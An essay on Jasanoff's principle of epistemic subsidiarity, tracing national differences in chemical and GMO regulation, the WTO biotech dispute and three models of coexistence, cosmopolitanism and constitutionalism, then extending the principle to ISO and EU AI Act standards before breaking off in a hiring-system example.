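# Epistemic subsidiarity and the choice between global and national AI standards

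## What epistemic subsidiarity means and the argument for it

Epistemic subsidiarity is a principle for regulating risky technologies across borders. It holds that a country's established way of turning expert knowledge into public decisions deserves protection, and that other governments and international bodies should not replace it without good reason. Sheila Jasanoff set out the principle in *Epistemic Subsidiarity* (2013), drawing on disputes over industrial chemicals and genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The article does not discuss artificial intelligence, but common technical standards for AI now raise a similar question.

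Jasanoff works in science and technology studies, which examines how scientists, governments and publics produce knowledge and come to accept it. Jasanoff also has a law degree (*Curriculum Vitae*), which is relevant because epistemic subsidiarity adapts an idea from constitutional design. Ordinary subsidiarity is the rule that the lowest level of government able to make a decision well should make it. Jasanoff and Joly (2019), in the interview *Sheila Jasanoff*, describe it as a cornerstone of European law. It is meant to leave room for local values on matters such as religion, family life and personal habits.

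Science usually overrides that kind of local claim. In Jasanoff's example, American public schools may not teach creationism, the religious doctrine that God created living things in their present form, no matter how many local parents want them to. Modern states also accept science as a reason to require vaccination of schoolchildren. But epistemic subsidiarity starts from the idea that if countries differ in how they bring science into public decisions, the method itself may be one of the local matters that subsidiarity ought to protect.

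### The same science and different decisions

Jasanoff recounts that industrial democracies used the "same science" but assessed the risks of hazardous chemicals, pesticides and food additives differently. In the 1970s, analysts had widely presumed that these countries would reach similar conclusions, since they had comparable economies and their officials read the same toxicology. *Citizens At Risk* (Jasanoff, 2002) reports that a four-country comparison in the mid-1980s found that European governments gave carcinogens lower priority than US agencies did and had not built comparable testing programmes. European countries were also slower to control airborne lead.

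In the 1990s the positions reversed over GMOs and Europe became the more cautious side, so the earlier difference can't be explained by Europeans simply worrying less. Jasanoff also rejects the usual alternative explanations. Protectionism is a poor one because European governments often supported GMO imports and met resistance from their own publics. Ignorance is no better, because around 2001 most American consumers did not know that modified ingredients were already common in their staple foods. These rebuttals are only a sentence or two each, and they don't rule out a mixture of causes.

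Jasanoff's own explanation is based on public reasoning, the institutional practices by which a state gathers evidence, settles expert disputes, involves lay people and justifies its decisions to them. Early biotechnology policy shows how these practices can lead governments to different positions before anyone runs a test. US policymakers decided that the process of genetic modification posed no new risks, so regulators had to assess only the products, and a modified tomato raised the same questions as any other new tomato. European countries regarded the process itself as uncertain and risky enough to call for precaution, so using it was already a reason for scrutiny. A feeding trial can show whether a particular tomato harms rats, but it can't settle whether to be suspicious of a new technique in general, because that depends on how much surprise a society will tolerate and on who has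 to prove what.

### What the principle protects

Jasanoff defines epistemic subsidiarity as the protection of "legitimate local and national preferences for institutionalized modes of public reasoning". She distinguishes the "what" of risk governance, meaning an outcome such as a ban, a licence or a permitted dose, from the "how", meaning the way a government reached that outcome and made it acceptable. Two countries can reach the same outcome in different ways. Much of Europe and the United States drifted into an informal moratorium on nuclear power, for instance, but Jasanoff notes that their technical justifications were not necessarily the same.

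Epistemic subsidiarity lets governments differ in how they gather evidence and decide when they have enough. It does not claim, as relativism would, that the facts themselves change at the border. A food that poisons people in Austria also poisons them in Ohio, even if the two governments assess it differently. National sovereignty would cover any decision a state makes, well reasoned or not, whereas epistemic subsidiarity covers only legitimate and institutionalised modes of reasoning, whether national or local.

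Civic epistemology is a concept closer to epistemic subsidiarity. Jasanoff, in *Civic Epistemologies*, uses the term for the "stylized, culturally specific ways" in which publics expect the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge. The term is descriptive, so a sociologist can record a country's civic epistemology without approving of it. Epistemic subsidiarity adds a claim about how outsiders should treat that civic epistemology.

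In a 2013 article comparing three countries, Jasanoff sorts expertise into three "bodies": the body of knowledge, the person of the expert, and the committee that advises the government.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of knowledge | Formally grounded knowledge ("sound science") | Empirically demonstrated facts (common knowledge) | Collectively reasoned knowledge (public knowledge) |
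| Expert | The most technically qualified | Experienced "safe hands" | Authorised representatives of institutions |
| Advisory committee | Pluralistic and interested, but fairly balanced | Members able to discern the public good | Representative, including all relevant views |

American procedure is meant to purify science of interests and place it outside politics, which Jasanoff calls a "view from nowhere". It does this through adversarial proceedings in which "interested and affected parties" may take part. British practice relies on people of proven judgement and on evidence that anyone could in principle see. German committees seek a result that others can retrace step by step (*nachvollziehbar*) by including every important perspective. If an international body chose its experts purely for their technical credentials, an American audience would probably find that normal, but a German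 one might ask which interests were not represented. Choosing experts with better credentials would not answer that question.

### The argument and its conclusion

Jasanoff does not number the premises, but the argument comes apart into four.

1. Standards for uncertain technologies combine facts with values.
2. Countries combine them through different institutions, which their own histories have settled.
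3. Those institutions deserve the kind of respect that outsiders give to a country's federal structure or its voting rules.
4. Harmonisation that treats risk assessment as science alone overrides those institutions without good grounds.

The claim about facts and values rests on co-production, the idea that knowledge about the world and the social order that uses it take shape together. In Future Earth's *'To be inclusive, you need more voices'*, Jasanoff distinguishes this from the everyday sense of the term, which is inviting more stakeholders to a meeting. Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, gives the link between chemicals and cancer as an example. Before governments could act on that link, there had to be toxicology tests, a profession able to run them, people willing to see themselves as exposed, and agencies with the authority to certify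 a finding while much was still unknown.

The comparison with federalism and voting is based on what the institutions do. Many government decisions are too technical for most citizens to check, so a country needs an accepted way of authorising experts to decide for them. Jasanoff considers agreement on this as much a part of how a people agrees to be governed as the division of powers.

The principle is fairly modest in its consequences. Jasanoff asks for "good grounds" before anyone replaces a national process with a harmonised one. The harmoniser must justify the change but is free to do so, and a country cannot block a common rule merely by pointing to its traditions. Paskalev (2017) applies the principle to the European Union in a legal study, *May Science Be with You*, and states explicitly that the higher level will often rightly prevail and that neither level has general priority.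 One ground for harmonising is that risks now move quickly across borders and cooperation between states does not always suffice to contain them, as Arcuri, Cafaggi and Simoncini (2013) observe in their *Opening Editorial to the Special Issue on Transnational Risks and Multilevel Governance*.

The premises support only a burden of justification, because a badly regulated chemical can harm neighbouring countries in a way that an odd voting system usually doesn't. The constitutional comparison seems to support a stronger conclusion, since nobody expects a country to change its voting system to make trade easier. If public reasoning deserved exactly that protection, a burden of justification would be too weak.

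The EU's GMO regime gives some evidence of what happens when a harmoniser doesn't justify imposing a common standard. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses each product, and a committee of national representatives then votes on a proposal from the European Commission. EFSA's panel counted laboratory evidence of safety as scientific and set aside most of the sceptical countries' concerns, such as the effect on existing farming. According to Paskalev, the committees did not reach a single decision for or against approval in about a decade, and EFSA's assurances persuaded only governments that already favoured the crop. GMOs are an extreme case, though. Paskalev grants that many EU assessments go unchallenged in every member state, which suggests that science-based harmonisation runs into trouble mainly where national publics have already debated the issue and reached their own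 conclusions.

### Facts that hold everywhere

Some measurements are valid everywhere, and any worthwhile principle has to accept this. According to a note in the interview by Jasanoff and Joly on GMOs, the toxicity of a food can count as universal knowledge, while effects on the environment and on farming practice are local. Paskalev similarly argues that a microbiologist is the right authority on how many rodents will die under given conditions, but that calling those conditions "safe" adds a human judgement.

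Chicken processing is a good test of this. American processors commonly rinse slaughtered birds in chlorine to kill salmonella. The EU banned the rinse in the 1990s, partly from fear of cancer, and relied on farm hygiene and early testing of live birds. Paskalev reports that both methods reduce the risk but neither eliminates it. Whether the rinse makes chicken safer depends on what happens on the farm beforehand, so chemists on both sides could agree on all the data and their governments could still reasonably choose differently.

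Even toxicity is less clear-cut than this suggests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first interpreted a 1985 study of mice as a sign that the weedkiller glyphosate might cause cancer, then re-examined the study in 1991 and cleared the product. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer used the same study in classifying glyphosate as a cancer hazard. Paskalev rightly takes the episode as proof that scientists can interpret the same evidence in different ways. But it does not support the claim about national institutions, because the sharpest reversal took place inside a single American agency.

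Jasanoff also recognises a case for keeping risk assessment apart from politics. She explains the formal separation as a defence against governments and, later, against companies that had captured decision-makers. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) add in *No funeral bells* that when the US National Research Council labelled risk assessment a science in 1983, it helped defeat a demand from industry and its allies for one central agency to carry out all federal risk assessments. Jasanoff answers that opening expert work to public scrutiny is different from handing it to special interests. That is fair, but anyone who gives up the separation should still protect scientists in some other way.

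The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a more philosophical version of the objection. She argues that democracies need a "procedure-independent" standard of correctness, by which some answers are right whatever process a society used to reach them. Jasanoff replies that subscribing to such a standard is different from working out where to find it. This is a good point about how to find right answers, but it leaves open whether they exist. Jasanoff goes further in the same essay, arguing that politics shapes the standards of correctness themselves. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, challenges this view by asking whether it is itself a fact that values cannot be separated from facts. If it is, at least one finding of science and technology studies holds everywhere. A defender of epistemic subsidiarity can accept this, because the principle needs only the narrower claim that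 decisions about uncertain technologies involve value judgements which evidence does not settle, and that claim can be true in every country.

### National styles and internal dissent

Describing a way of reasoning as American or German can become stereotyping. Americans disagree with one another about science at least as fiercely as they disagree with Europeans. *Epistemic Jurisdictions* (Winickoff, 2015), for example, discusses the 2007 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to sue the EPA for failing to regulate carbon dioxide. Scholars can also apply the labels inconsistently. Paskalev, a sympathetic reader, attaches the "view from nowhere" to Germany, while Jasanoff attaches it to the United States. Jasanoff left open how to deal with variation within states and how many civic epistemologies there are, according to a summary of her talk in STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge,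 Power & Politics*.

The best reply is that the principle protects institutions, which are easier to identify than national characters. In the United States, one statute opens the records of advisory committees and another gives citizens access to government documents, and both bind even Americans who dislike them. Massachusetts also pursued its dispute in court, as parties are expected to do in an adversarial system. Because this kind of dissent takes place within a national style, it is weak evidence that no such style exists.

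The Covid-19 pandemic is harder to reconcile with the argument for epistemic subsidiarity. Jasanoff argues that the authority of science proved most fragile in the United States, the country whose dominant civic epistemology depends most on keeping facts and values strictly apart. She describes that commitment as one that intellectual and professional elites propagate. If she is right, the "preference" that the principle protects may belong largely to the people who run the institutions. Other countries also have less reason to respect a national style of reasoning that much of its own public no longer trusts.

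### The missing test of legitimacy

The argument depends on the word "legitimate", which the 2013 article does not define. Long habit alone can't make a practice legitimate. British trust in "safe hands" has risks that don't show in a table. Jasanoff blames professional secrecy, deference to expertise and a lack of investigative zeal for allowing the doctor Harold Shipman to kill as many as 300 patients between 1977 and 1998. Similarly, few people think that outsiders must respect voting rules designed to keep a minority from voting.

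A school district might defend teaching creationism by saying that its community has its own way of knowing, and the definition of epistemic subsidiarity does protect "local" preferences. Jasanoff uses creationism only to show that science may override religious claims in public institutions, but the district's argument can also be answered directly. Creationism is a doctrine rather than a way of knowing, and the district is asking to exempt a particular conclusion from testing. The court that ruled against the school district of Dover, Pennsylvania, in 2005 heard expert witnesses from both sides, as American courts ordinarily do. The doctrine failed by the country's own standards of public reasoning, with no foreign body involved.

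Paskalev generalises this into a reply to the worry about junk science, arguing that other countries owe respect only to claims that have passed through the "sieve" of a nation's established practices. This works when those practices are sound. But where an industry has captured the regulator, or a government punishes scientists who contradict it, bad claims get through easily and the reply becomes circular.

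A test could be drawn from Jasanoff's other work. Jasanoff and Simmet hold that public facts last only where the process behind them has "fairness, transparency, criticism, and appeal". In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, Jasanoff lists seven questions to ask of any expert process, including who set the experts' questions, who oversees the experts, and what openings exist for contrary views. A captured regulator would do badly on the first of these questions, and a censoring state would do badly on the last. But older British practice would also do badly, and so perhaps would the closed-door negotiations that Jasanoff finds more accepted in many European countries than in America. Applied strictly, the test would rule out some of the styles that the principle exists to protect, so it can serve only as a minimum.

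The definition gives a reason to set that minimum at criticism and appeal. Epistemic subsidiarity protects preferences, and nobody can tell whether citizens prefer a procedure if they cannot criticise it or appeal against its results. An authoritarian government could still argue that a harmonised standard is bad, but it could not use epistemic subsidiarity to defend procedures that its own people cannot contest.

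## Three models for handling national differences

A country whose experts face open criticism and appeal still has to trade with countries that reason differently. Jasanoff describes three ways of managing this, which she calls coexistence, cosmopolitanism and constitutionalism. She draws each from existing regulatory practice but treats them as ideal types that no real regime fully matches. Coexistence requires only that states not interfere with one another. Cosmopolitanism requires them to understand one another's reasons, and constitutionalism requires them to agree on the place of science in government.

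### Coexistence

Under coexistence, each state judges risk in its own way and does not have to defer to any other. Its only obligation to other states is not to undermine their choices. Officials therefore concentrate on stopping unwanted products at the border.

Jasanoff's example is the EU's policy on growing GM and non-GM crops near each other. The policy protects the freedom of farmers and shoppers to choose between the two, a choice they would lose if modified genes spread into ordinary crops. It does not let countries accept different levels of risk from an authorised GMO, but Jasanoff argues that it makes room for epistemic subsidiarity in practice, because each country balances the two kinds of farming after its own kind of debate. Britain held a nationwide public consultation, *GM Nation?*, in 2003, whereas its earlier consultations had mostly gone to people officials had selected.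 Germans argued about whether legislation gave citizens clear enough standards. Austria insisted on deciding for itself which technologies to allow on its territory, as it had with nuclear power.

Coexistence requires containment, meaning barriers that keep GM and non-GM crops apart. The United States also relied on containment, but not to achieve coexistence. At the Asilomar meeting in 1975, influential molecular biologists concluded that physical and biological barriers could control the risks of GMOs, an idea they borrowed from civilian nuclear power. The American approach assumes that a central body of experts can predict the hazards, while coexistence leaves more room for disagreement about what is hazardous.

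Jasanoff cites Javier Lezaun's research on European beekeepers, whose honey bees collect pollen regardless of how fields are separated. Organic honey producers therefore cannot guarantee that their bees fed only on non-GM plants, and beekeepers became a new political group that questioned whether GM and non-GM crops could coexist at all. According to Paskalev, the claim that GM maize could not spread beyond a fairly narrow perimeter seemed well established until bee colonies entered the test environment. The spread of pollen is hard to predict even without bees. Van Zwanenberg reports in *The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy* that measurements taken 100 metres from GM oilseed rape varied between data sets by nine orders of magnitude.

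Because bees spread GM pollen, a coexistence regime can't guarantee purity, but it could still work if it tolerated traces of that pollen. Someone would then have to decide how much is tolerable in honey that crosses borders, and countries that disagree about GMOs will probably disagree about that too. Coexistence would therefore require the kind of common decision it was meant to avoid.

EU law has since moved towards coexistence between whole countries. In 2010 the Commission proposed letting member states ban the cultivation of authorised GMOs on their own territory, and the EU adopted the change in 2015. Paskalev, writing soon afterwards, describes governments as "flocking" to use it. A government may not base its ban on grounds that conflict with EFSA's risk assessment, so Austria can keep a crop out only for reasons other than the safety questions EFSA has already answered. This protects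 a country's decision without protecting the reasoning behind it, which makes it closer to ordinary subsidiarity than to epistemic subsidiarity. Paskalev also warns that bans on openly non-scientific grounds could conflict with WTO rules. National bans also don't stop pollen from drifting in from a neighbouring country's fields.

### Cosmopolitanism and unequal power

Cosmopolitanism requires more of states, which should try to understand the grounds for one another's decisions and respect any choice that does not jeopardise their own legitimate aims. In the early 1990s, for example, Denmark and Austria objected when Britain approved a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape. They argued that farmers might spray more and that the crop might breed with wild relatives to produce resistant weeds. As van Zwanenberg recounts, Britain had acknowledged both possibilities but set them aside, classing extra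 spraying as a result of crop management and resistant weeds as an "agricultural problem" rather than environmental harm. Denmark, however, drew its drinking water from the ground and was trying to keep farm chemicals out of it. A cosmopolitan regulator would have accepted this as a good reason for Denmark to refuse the crop, even if Britain went ahead. The Commission instead overruled such objections and approved the crops for the whole EU.

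Jasanoff's main example of how cosmopolitanism fails is the 1984 gas disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant's process required large stores of methyl isocyanate, an extremely dangerous and little-studied compound. Americans had tolerated such storage in a thinly populated valley in West Virginia, but Bhopal was a dense city with no experience of catastrophic chemical risks. Jasanoff argues that technical standards carry unstated assumptions about how a society will handle accidents and compensate the injured. Union Carbide moved its technology to India without the conditions those assumptions required.

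The victims' lawyers sued in the United States, where damages were likely to be higher, and argued that India's legal system was not mature enough for claims of this size. In 1986 a US federal judge rejected that argument and sent the case to India under *forum non conveniens*, the doctrine that lets a court decline a case that a foreign court is better placed to hear. Indian lawyers then developed new theories of liability for risks that companies move across borders. One would have held a whole corporate enterprise liable, and another would have provided relief to victims before a final judgment. Jasanoff reports that none of this influenced American law, even though chemical technology had moved easily from the United States to India.

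The example is less clear-cut than Jasanoff suggests. The judge formally showed respect for Indian institutions, while the victims' own lawyers did not. But this respect required little of the American side, because an American court still decided where the case would go and American law did not have to change in light of the result. This is a serious objection to epistemic subsidiarity in general, because a powerful state can praise a weaker state's right to its own methods while leaving it to deal with a hazard that came from abroad. India also lacked the administrative and scientific resources to cope with the disaster, and protecting its style of reasoning would not have supplied them.

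### The GMO dispute at the World Trade Organization

Jasanoff and four colleagues tried to bring a cosmopolitan approach into trade law when the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's GMO restrictions in 2003. In *European Communities*, Howse and Horn call the case a harder test of WTO dispute settlement than any before it. The complaint covered a general halt in GMO approvals, delays to particular products, and bans that individual member states kept on products the EU had already approved.

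The central treaty was the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which governs rules that protect human, animal and plant health. It requires governments to base these rules on a risk assessment and not to maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally while it looks for more. The treaty also prohibits undue delay in approving products. The definition of a risk assessment therefore mattered a great deal. The United States presented it as a factual exercise for experts, with public values considered only afterwards.

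Busch, Grove-White and colleagues disputed this in *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2004). Jasanoff and Winickoff were among the five authors, who wrote as *amici curiae*, outsiders offering advice to a tribunal. Jasanoff's 2013 article dates the brief to 2003, but the brief is dated 30 April 2004 and cites a US submission from nine days earlier.

The brief sorts risks by certainty, which is how well established the relevant knowledge is, and consensus, which is how far people agree on the questions to ask, the methods to use and the values to protect. According to the brief, earlier WTO disputes over salmon and asbestos combined high certainty with high consensus, so a conventional assessment could be enough. GMOs were low on both, so public deliberation had to be part of the assessment.

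The brief cited changes in American regulation as evidence that the science was unsettled. US regulators had registered StarLink, a GM maize, for animal feed but not for human food. After expert panels found a "medium probability" that its protein was an allergen, the government stopped allowing such split registrations. In another case, ProdiGene failed to clear a test field of maize that it had modified to produce pharmaceuticals. An unknown quantity of the maize got into about 500,000 bushels of harvested soybeans, which the Department of Agriculture ordered destroyed. The brief argued that if American regulators were still revising their methods, a slow European decision might be prudence rather than undue delay.

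The scheme is useful, but it leaves open who decides where a technology belongs. The United States would not have accepted that GMOs were a case of low certainty. Even asbestos is a doubtful example of consensus, since regulators may either group all asbestos fibres together or treat the types separately (Jasanoff 2013). A government that wants more freedom to regulate has a reason to emphasise uncertainty, and an exporter has a reason to play it down.

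In their brief, Busch and colleagues argued that the WTO panel should conduct a modest review, like an administrative tribunal, checking whether a government had reached its decision properly instead of judging the scientific merits. By requiring "reasoned and accountable decisionmaking" that took account of the evidence, the panel could distinguish genuine regulatory differences from protectionism. They also wanted the panel to identify the relevant questions before choosing its experts, who might include social scientists or people with farming expertise.

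### What the panel decided

The panel consulted six scientists, whose fields included entomology, ecology, food technology and crop genetics, and put 114 written questions to them, according to its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006). It said it found it unnecessary to take the outside briefs into account. *Biotech Panel Report* (2006), a commentary on the ruling, criticises the panel for not describing what the briefs contributed. The WTO's *DSU*, a guide to the organisation's dispute rules, explains that panels are free to disregard such briefs.

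*Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US Trade Representative's record of the case, sets out the main findings. Europe had operated an undeclared moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 that caused undue delay. There was also undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products at issue. All of the national bans broke the treaty because none was based on a risk assessment that met the treaty's definition.

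Later accounts of the ruling differ. Winickoff's abstract for *Epistemic Jurisdictions* says that the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Europe for "procedural irregularity rather than scientific insufficiency". But there was no appellate ruling. The case summary *EC* lists only the panel's report, which WTO members adopted on 21 November 2006. The abstract's description of the grounds is accurate for the delays but not for the national bans. InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006) explains that the panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision, which did not itself need a risk assessment. For the bans, the panel saw no sign that there was too little evidence for a risk assessment, and it presumed that they lacked sufficient scientific support.

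The panel also declined to say whether precaution is a general principle of international law. According to the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* of the interim report, the panel did not examine whether Europe may require approval before GMOs go on sale, a question the complainants had not raised. Europe could therefore keep its own approval system.

The finding on national bans does the most damage to epistemic subsidiarity, because individual countries had departed from the EU's common assessment and the panel held them to the treaty's definition of a proper assessment. The moratorium is a much weaker case for the principle. European representatives categorically denied to the panel that it existed, and a policy its makers deny can hardly count as reasoned and accountable, so it would probably have failed the test in the academics' own brief.

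Losing the case did not force Europe to change course quickly. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, but the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration the following month. Van Zwanenberg reports that Germany, France, Austria and Italy banned crops that the Commission had approved in the 2000s, and kept the bans after the Commission ruled them illegal. A small economy might have found it harder to resist the pressure. The panel acknowledged that the proceedings had been difficult for all the parties, and perhaps for Argentina in particular as a developing country. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, considers developing countries' biotechnology policies central to the dispute. The United States had complained that Europe's moratorium contributed to some of these countries' decisions to restrict GMO trade, so the two largest parties were also competing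 over whose approach poorer countries would follow.

### Constitutionalism

Jasanoff did not expect the brief to succeed and calls it an experiment, but she takes its failure as a reason to think more seriously about constitutionalism. In this model, shared higher norms govern national differences and specify what jurisdictions owe one another. It is the most demanding of the three because the norms would have to cover principles that countries may never have written down.

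Those principles concern what Jasanoff calls the constitutional position of science. Science enables and limits what governments and citizens may do, much as a constitution does, but the rules are scattered and no legal textbook sets them out. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), for example, the US Supreme Court set a new rule for admitting scientific evidence in court, and the rule contains a theory of how science works. Administrative law settles which decisions officials may delegate to experts and how those experts answer to the public. Constitutionalism would require countries to recognise such commitments and international bodies to respect them.

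The WTO panel asked its scientific experts to act as individuals and not as representatives of any organisation, which fits American ideas of expertise better than German ones. Under constitutionalism, the panel would have had to recognise this as a choice between national traditions and justify it.

Jasanoff calls the model an "elusive goal" because national regulators still largely don't examine the role they give to science. Officials who see their own risk assessments simply as science won't recognize the national commitments in them, and so can't explain those commitments to others or negotiate over them. She also leaves open where the shared norms would come from, which she identifies as the central problem for such a regime.

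The SPS Agreement already consists of shared higher norms that give science a definite role, and the national bans failed under it. Constitutionalism therefore protects national ways of reasoning only if the norms have the right content, and agreeing on that content is itself a kind of harmonisation. Such agreement may still be worthwhile, since a common rule about giving reasons restricts countries less than a common method of assessing risk.

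### Why EU regulators lost authority

Paskalev considers constitutionalism the only one of the three models robust enough to be acceptable. He uses epistemic subsidiarity to explain why the EU's GMO regulators lost authority. He starts from the idea that an institution has authority only when people generally accept its claim to have it. Institutions support such claims with something people already trust, such as tradition or elections. Transnational bodies usually lack these and turn to science, but science can support their claims only if the public already trusts it, and much of that trust comes from national institutions.

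When EFSA and a national body might disagree, EU law requires EFSA to make sure that both have all the relevant information, as if disagreement came from missing data. But sharing data did not settle the dispute over Amflora, a GM starch potato. According to a dissent from EFSA's opinion, antibiotic resistance genes were unlikely to transfer from the potato in any one instance, but given the scale of the planned use, the cumulative probability ranged from "unlikely to high". Most of the panel's microbiologists did not consider the scale of production relevant to their assessment, but it was the opponents' main concern.

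At a minimum, Paskalev proposes that expert bodies state their assumptions and let others challenge them, starting when officials write the experts' terms of reference. This could improve the science as well as its reception. In Cumbria, in northern England, scientists predicted that radioactive contamination would clear from pastures within weeks, but their studies had used a type of soil that was common everywhere except there. Van Zwanenberg describes a case in which regulators applied assumptions unevenly. British advisers discounted a laboratory study in which GM maize harmed lacewings, insects that prey on crop pests, because lacewings in real fields eat a more varied diet. Critics called this reasoning sound but noted that regulators routinely accepted laboratory studies that found no harm.

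Paskalev also suggests that a higher authority should override a lower one because its knowledge takes more local concerns into account, not because its science is superior. Alternatively, the assessment could go to whichever level best combines expertise with the ability to include those concerns. He cites the Forest Stewardship Council, a private timber certifier that had no legal powers and had to win acceptance by including different interests. More businesses were joining it while governments were opting out of the GMO regime. He concedes that the comparison may be unfair, and it probably is, because a business that dislikes the council's rules need not join.

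Pesticide law suggests that considering more concerns does not guarantee effective regulation. Van Zwanenberg describes EU legislation that took effect in 2011 and required regulators to compare pesticides with less hazardous alternatives, including non-chemical ones. It also banned substances with serious intrinsic hazards. By 2019 the ban had removed only one active ingredient, the comparisons had led to no replacements, and governments and industry were still arguing over what the rules meant. Paskalev's proposal may make a decision easier to accept, but it can also give opponents more chances to delay it.

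The table compares the three models.

| Model | What states owe one another | What the model needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Not to undermine one another's choices | Reliable barriers between products | Bees and pollen cross the barriers, and any tolerated level of mixing needs a common decision |
| Cosmopolitanism | To understand and respect one another's reasons | Enough equality for ideas to travel both ways | Powerful states and courts set the terms |
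| Constitutionalism | To follow shared norms on the role of science in government | Countries that can state their own assumptions about science | Officials treat those assumptions as science itself, and the source of the norms is unsettled |

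## Applying the principle to global technical standards for AI

No published work appears to apply the term "epistemic subsidiarity" to AI standards, so applying it to them extends Jasanoff's principle. The extension is plausible because setting AI standards also means deciding how to measure a risk, how much evidence is enough and who may judge it. Governments already regulate AI differently. The EU imposes duties before a product goes on sale, the United States relies mostly on sectoral rules, voluntary standards and liability after harm, and China combines industrial policy with targeted interventions. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) attributes the differences to "distinct legal traditions and philosophies of regulation".

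### What Jasanoff has said about AI

In the 2024 Harvard Gazette podcast *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is AI friend or foe?*, Jasanoff complained that people link AI with extinction without explaining how it would happen, but describe its promised benefits in detail. She argued that societies invest in accelerators and neglect brakes, including the monitoring that would reveal harm. When the host asked about regulation "beyond just ethics", she replied that regulation is "a profoundly ethical act" because it expresses a population's collective values.

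She came closest to the subject of standards in a remark about ethics teaching, when she warned that turning ethics into a set of modular principles ends up "standardizing the moral faculties". She was discussing bioethics and university courses, so the warning may not apply to fairness tests.

Jasanoff's lectures are more about law and democracy than about AI. The abstract of a 2023 keynote, the Holberg Prize's *Constitutions 2.0*, calls for constitutional thinking "at a transnational level", with a focus on the digital revolution. According to the University of Oxford's *The Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, in 2025 she disputed the idea that law always lags behind technology and that scientists and engineers should therefore take the lead in regulating themselves. The announcement of an October 2026 lecture, the American Philosophical Society's *A Constitution for the 21st Century*, objects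 that decisions about technologies for managing data, genes and climate largely bypass democratic processes. These views fit her earlier work, but they don't include a position on who should write AI standards.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Their members are national standards bodies. The committee's European counterpart is JTC 21. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers both committees so that a wider range of groups can take part in European drafting.

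ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies a management system for AI. To comply, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, and keep checking its own controls. An outside auditor can certify compliance. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum level of fairness, so two certified companies could reach opposite decisions about the same system.

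ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but trade law can give such standards more weight. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. If it follows the standard to pursue such an aim, the WTO presumes that its regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

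This nearly reverses Jasanoff's burden of justification. Jasanoff wants whoever replaces a national process to have good grounds, whereas under the trade rule the country that departs from the common standard is expected to give a reason. The reversal is only partial. In a 2002 dispute over which fish Europeans could sell as sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body required Peru, the complaining country, to prove that the international standard would serve the EU's aims, and Peru did so. The agreement also covers only goods, so an AI model that a company offers purely as an online service may fall outside it.

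The EU's AI Act gives standards force more directly. The European Commission asks two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a harmonised standard. It then checks the text against the Act, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if satisfied. The Commission stated, in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting, that the law automatically deems companies compliant when they rely on a cited standard. A company can try to show compliance another way, but without that certainty.

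Member states have little room to vary the text. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard, carries a notice that members must give the final version the status of a national standard "without any alteration". The EU itself commissioned a separate standard rather than adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which starts from an organisation's own objectives, because it wanted one built around people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Epistemic subsidiarity might support the EU's reasons for departing from the international standard, but the EU then gave its own members much less freedom to do the same.

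### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission's 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, a new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

National members normally comment and vote on a draft at an "enquiry" stage and take a formal vote later. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that they could skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the enquiry will be addressed in the next version. This is a drawback under epistemic subsidiarity, because a country's engineers, unions and regulators can use the enquiry to object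 through their national body. If a German committee finds a real flaw, companies may be using the flawed text before anyone corrects it.

The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Other standards are further behind: the risk management draft went to enquiry only in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, lists publication for January 2027.

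The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties that these standards support. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and late national arrangements for oversight and conformity assessment as reasons for the delay, because together they had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Since the national arrangements were late too, the delay is not simply evidence against common standards.

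### One hiring system and several judgements

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to shortlist job applicants. The system selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 38 of 100 from group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, and the gap is 12 percentage points. Anyone who repeats these calculations will get the same results in any country.

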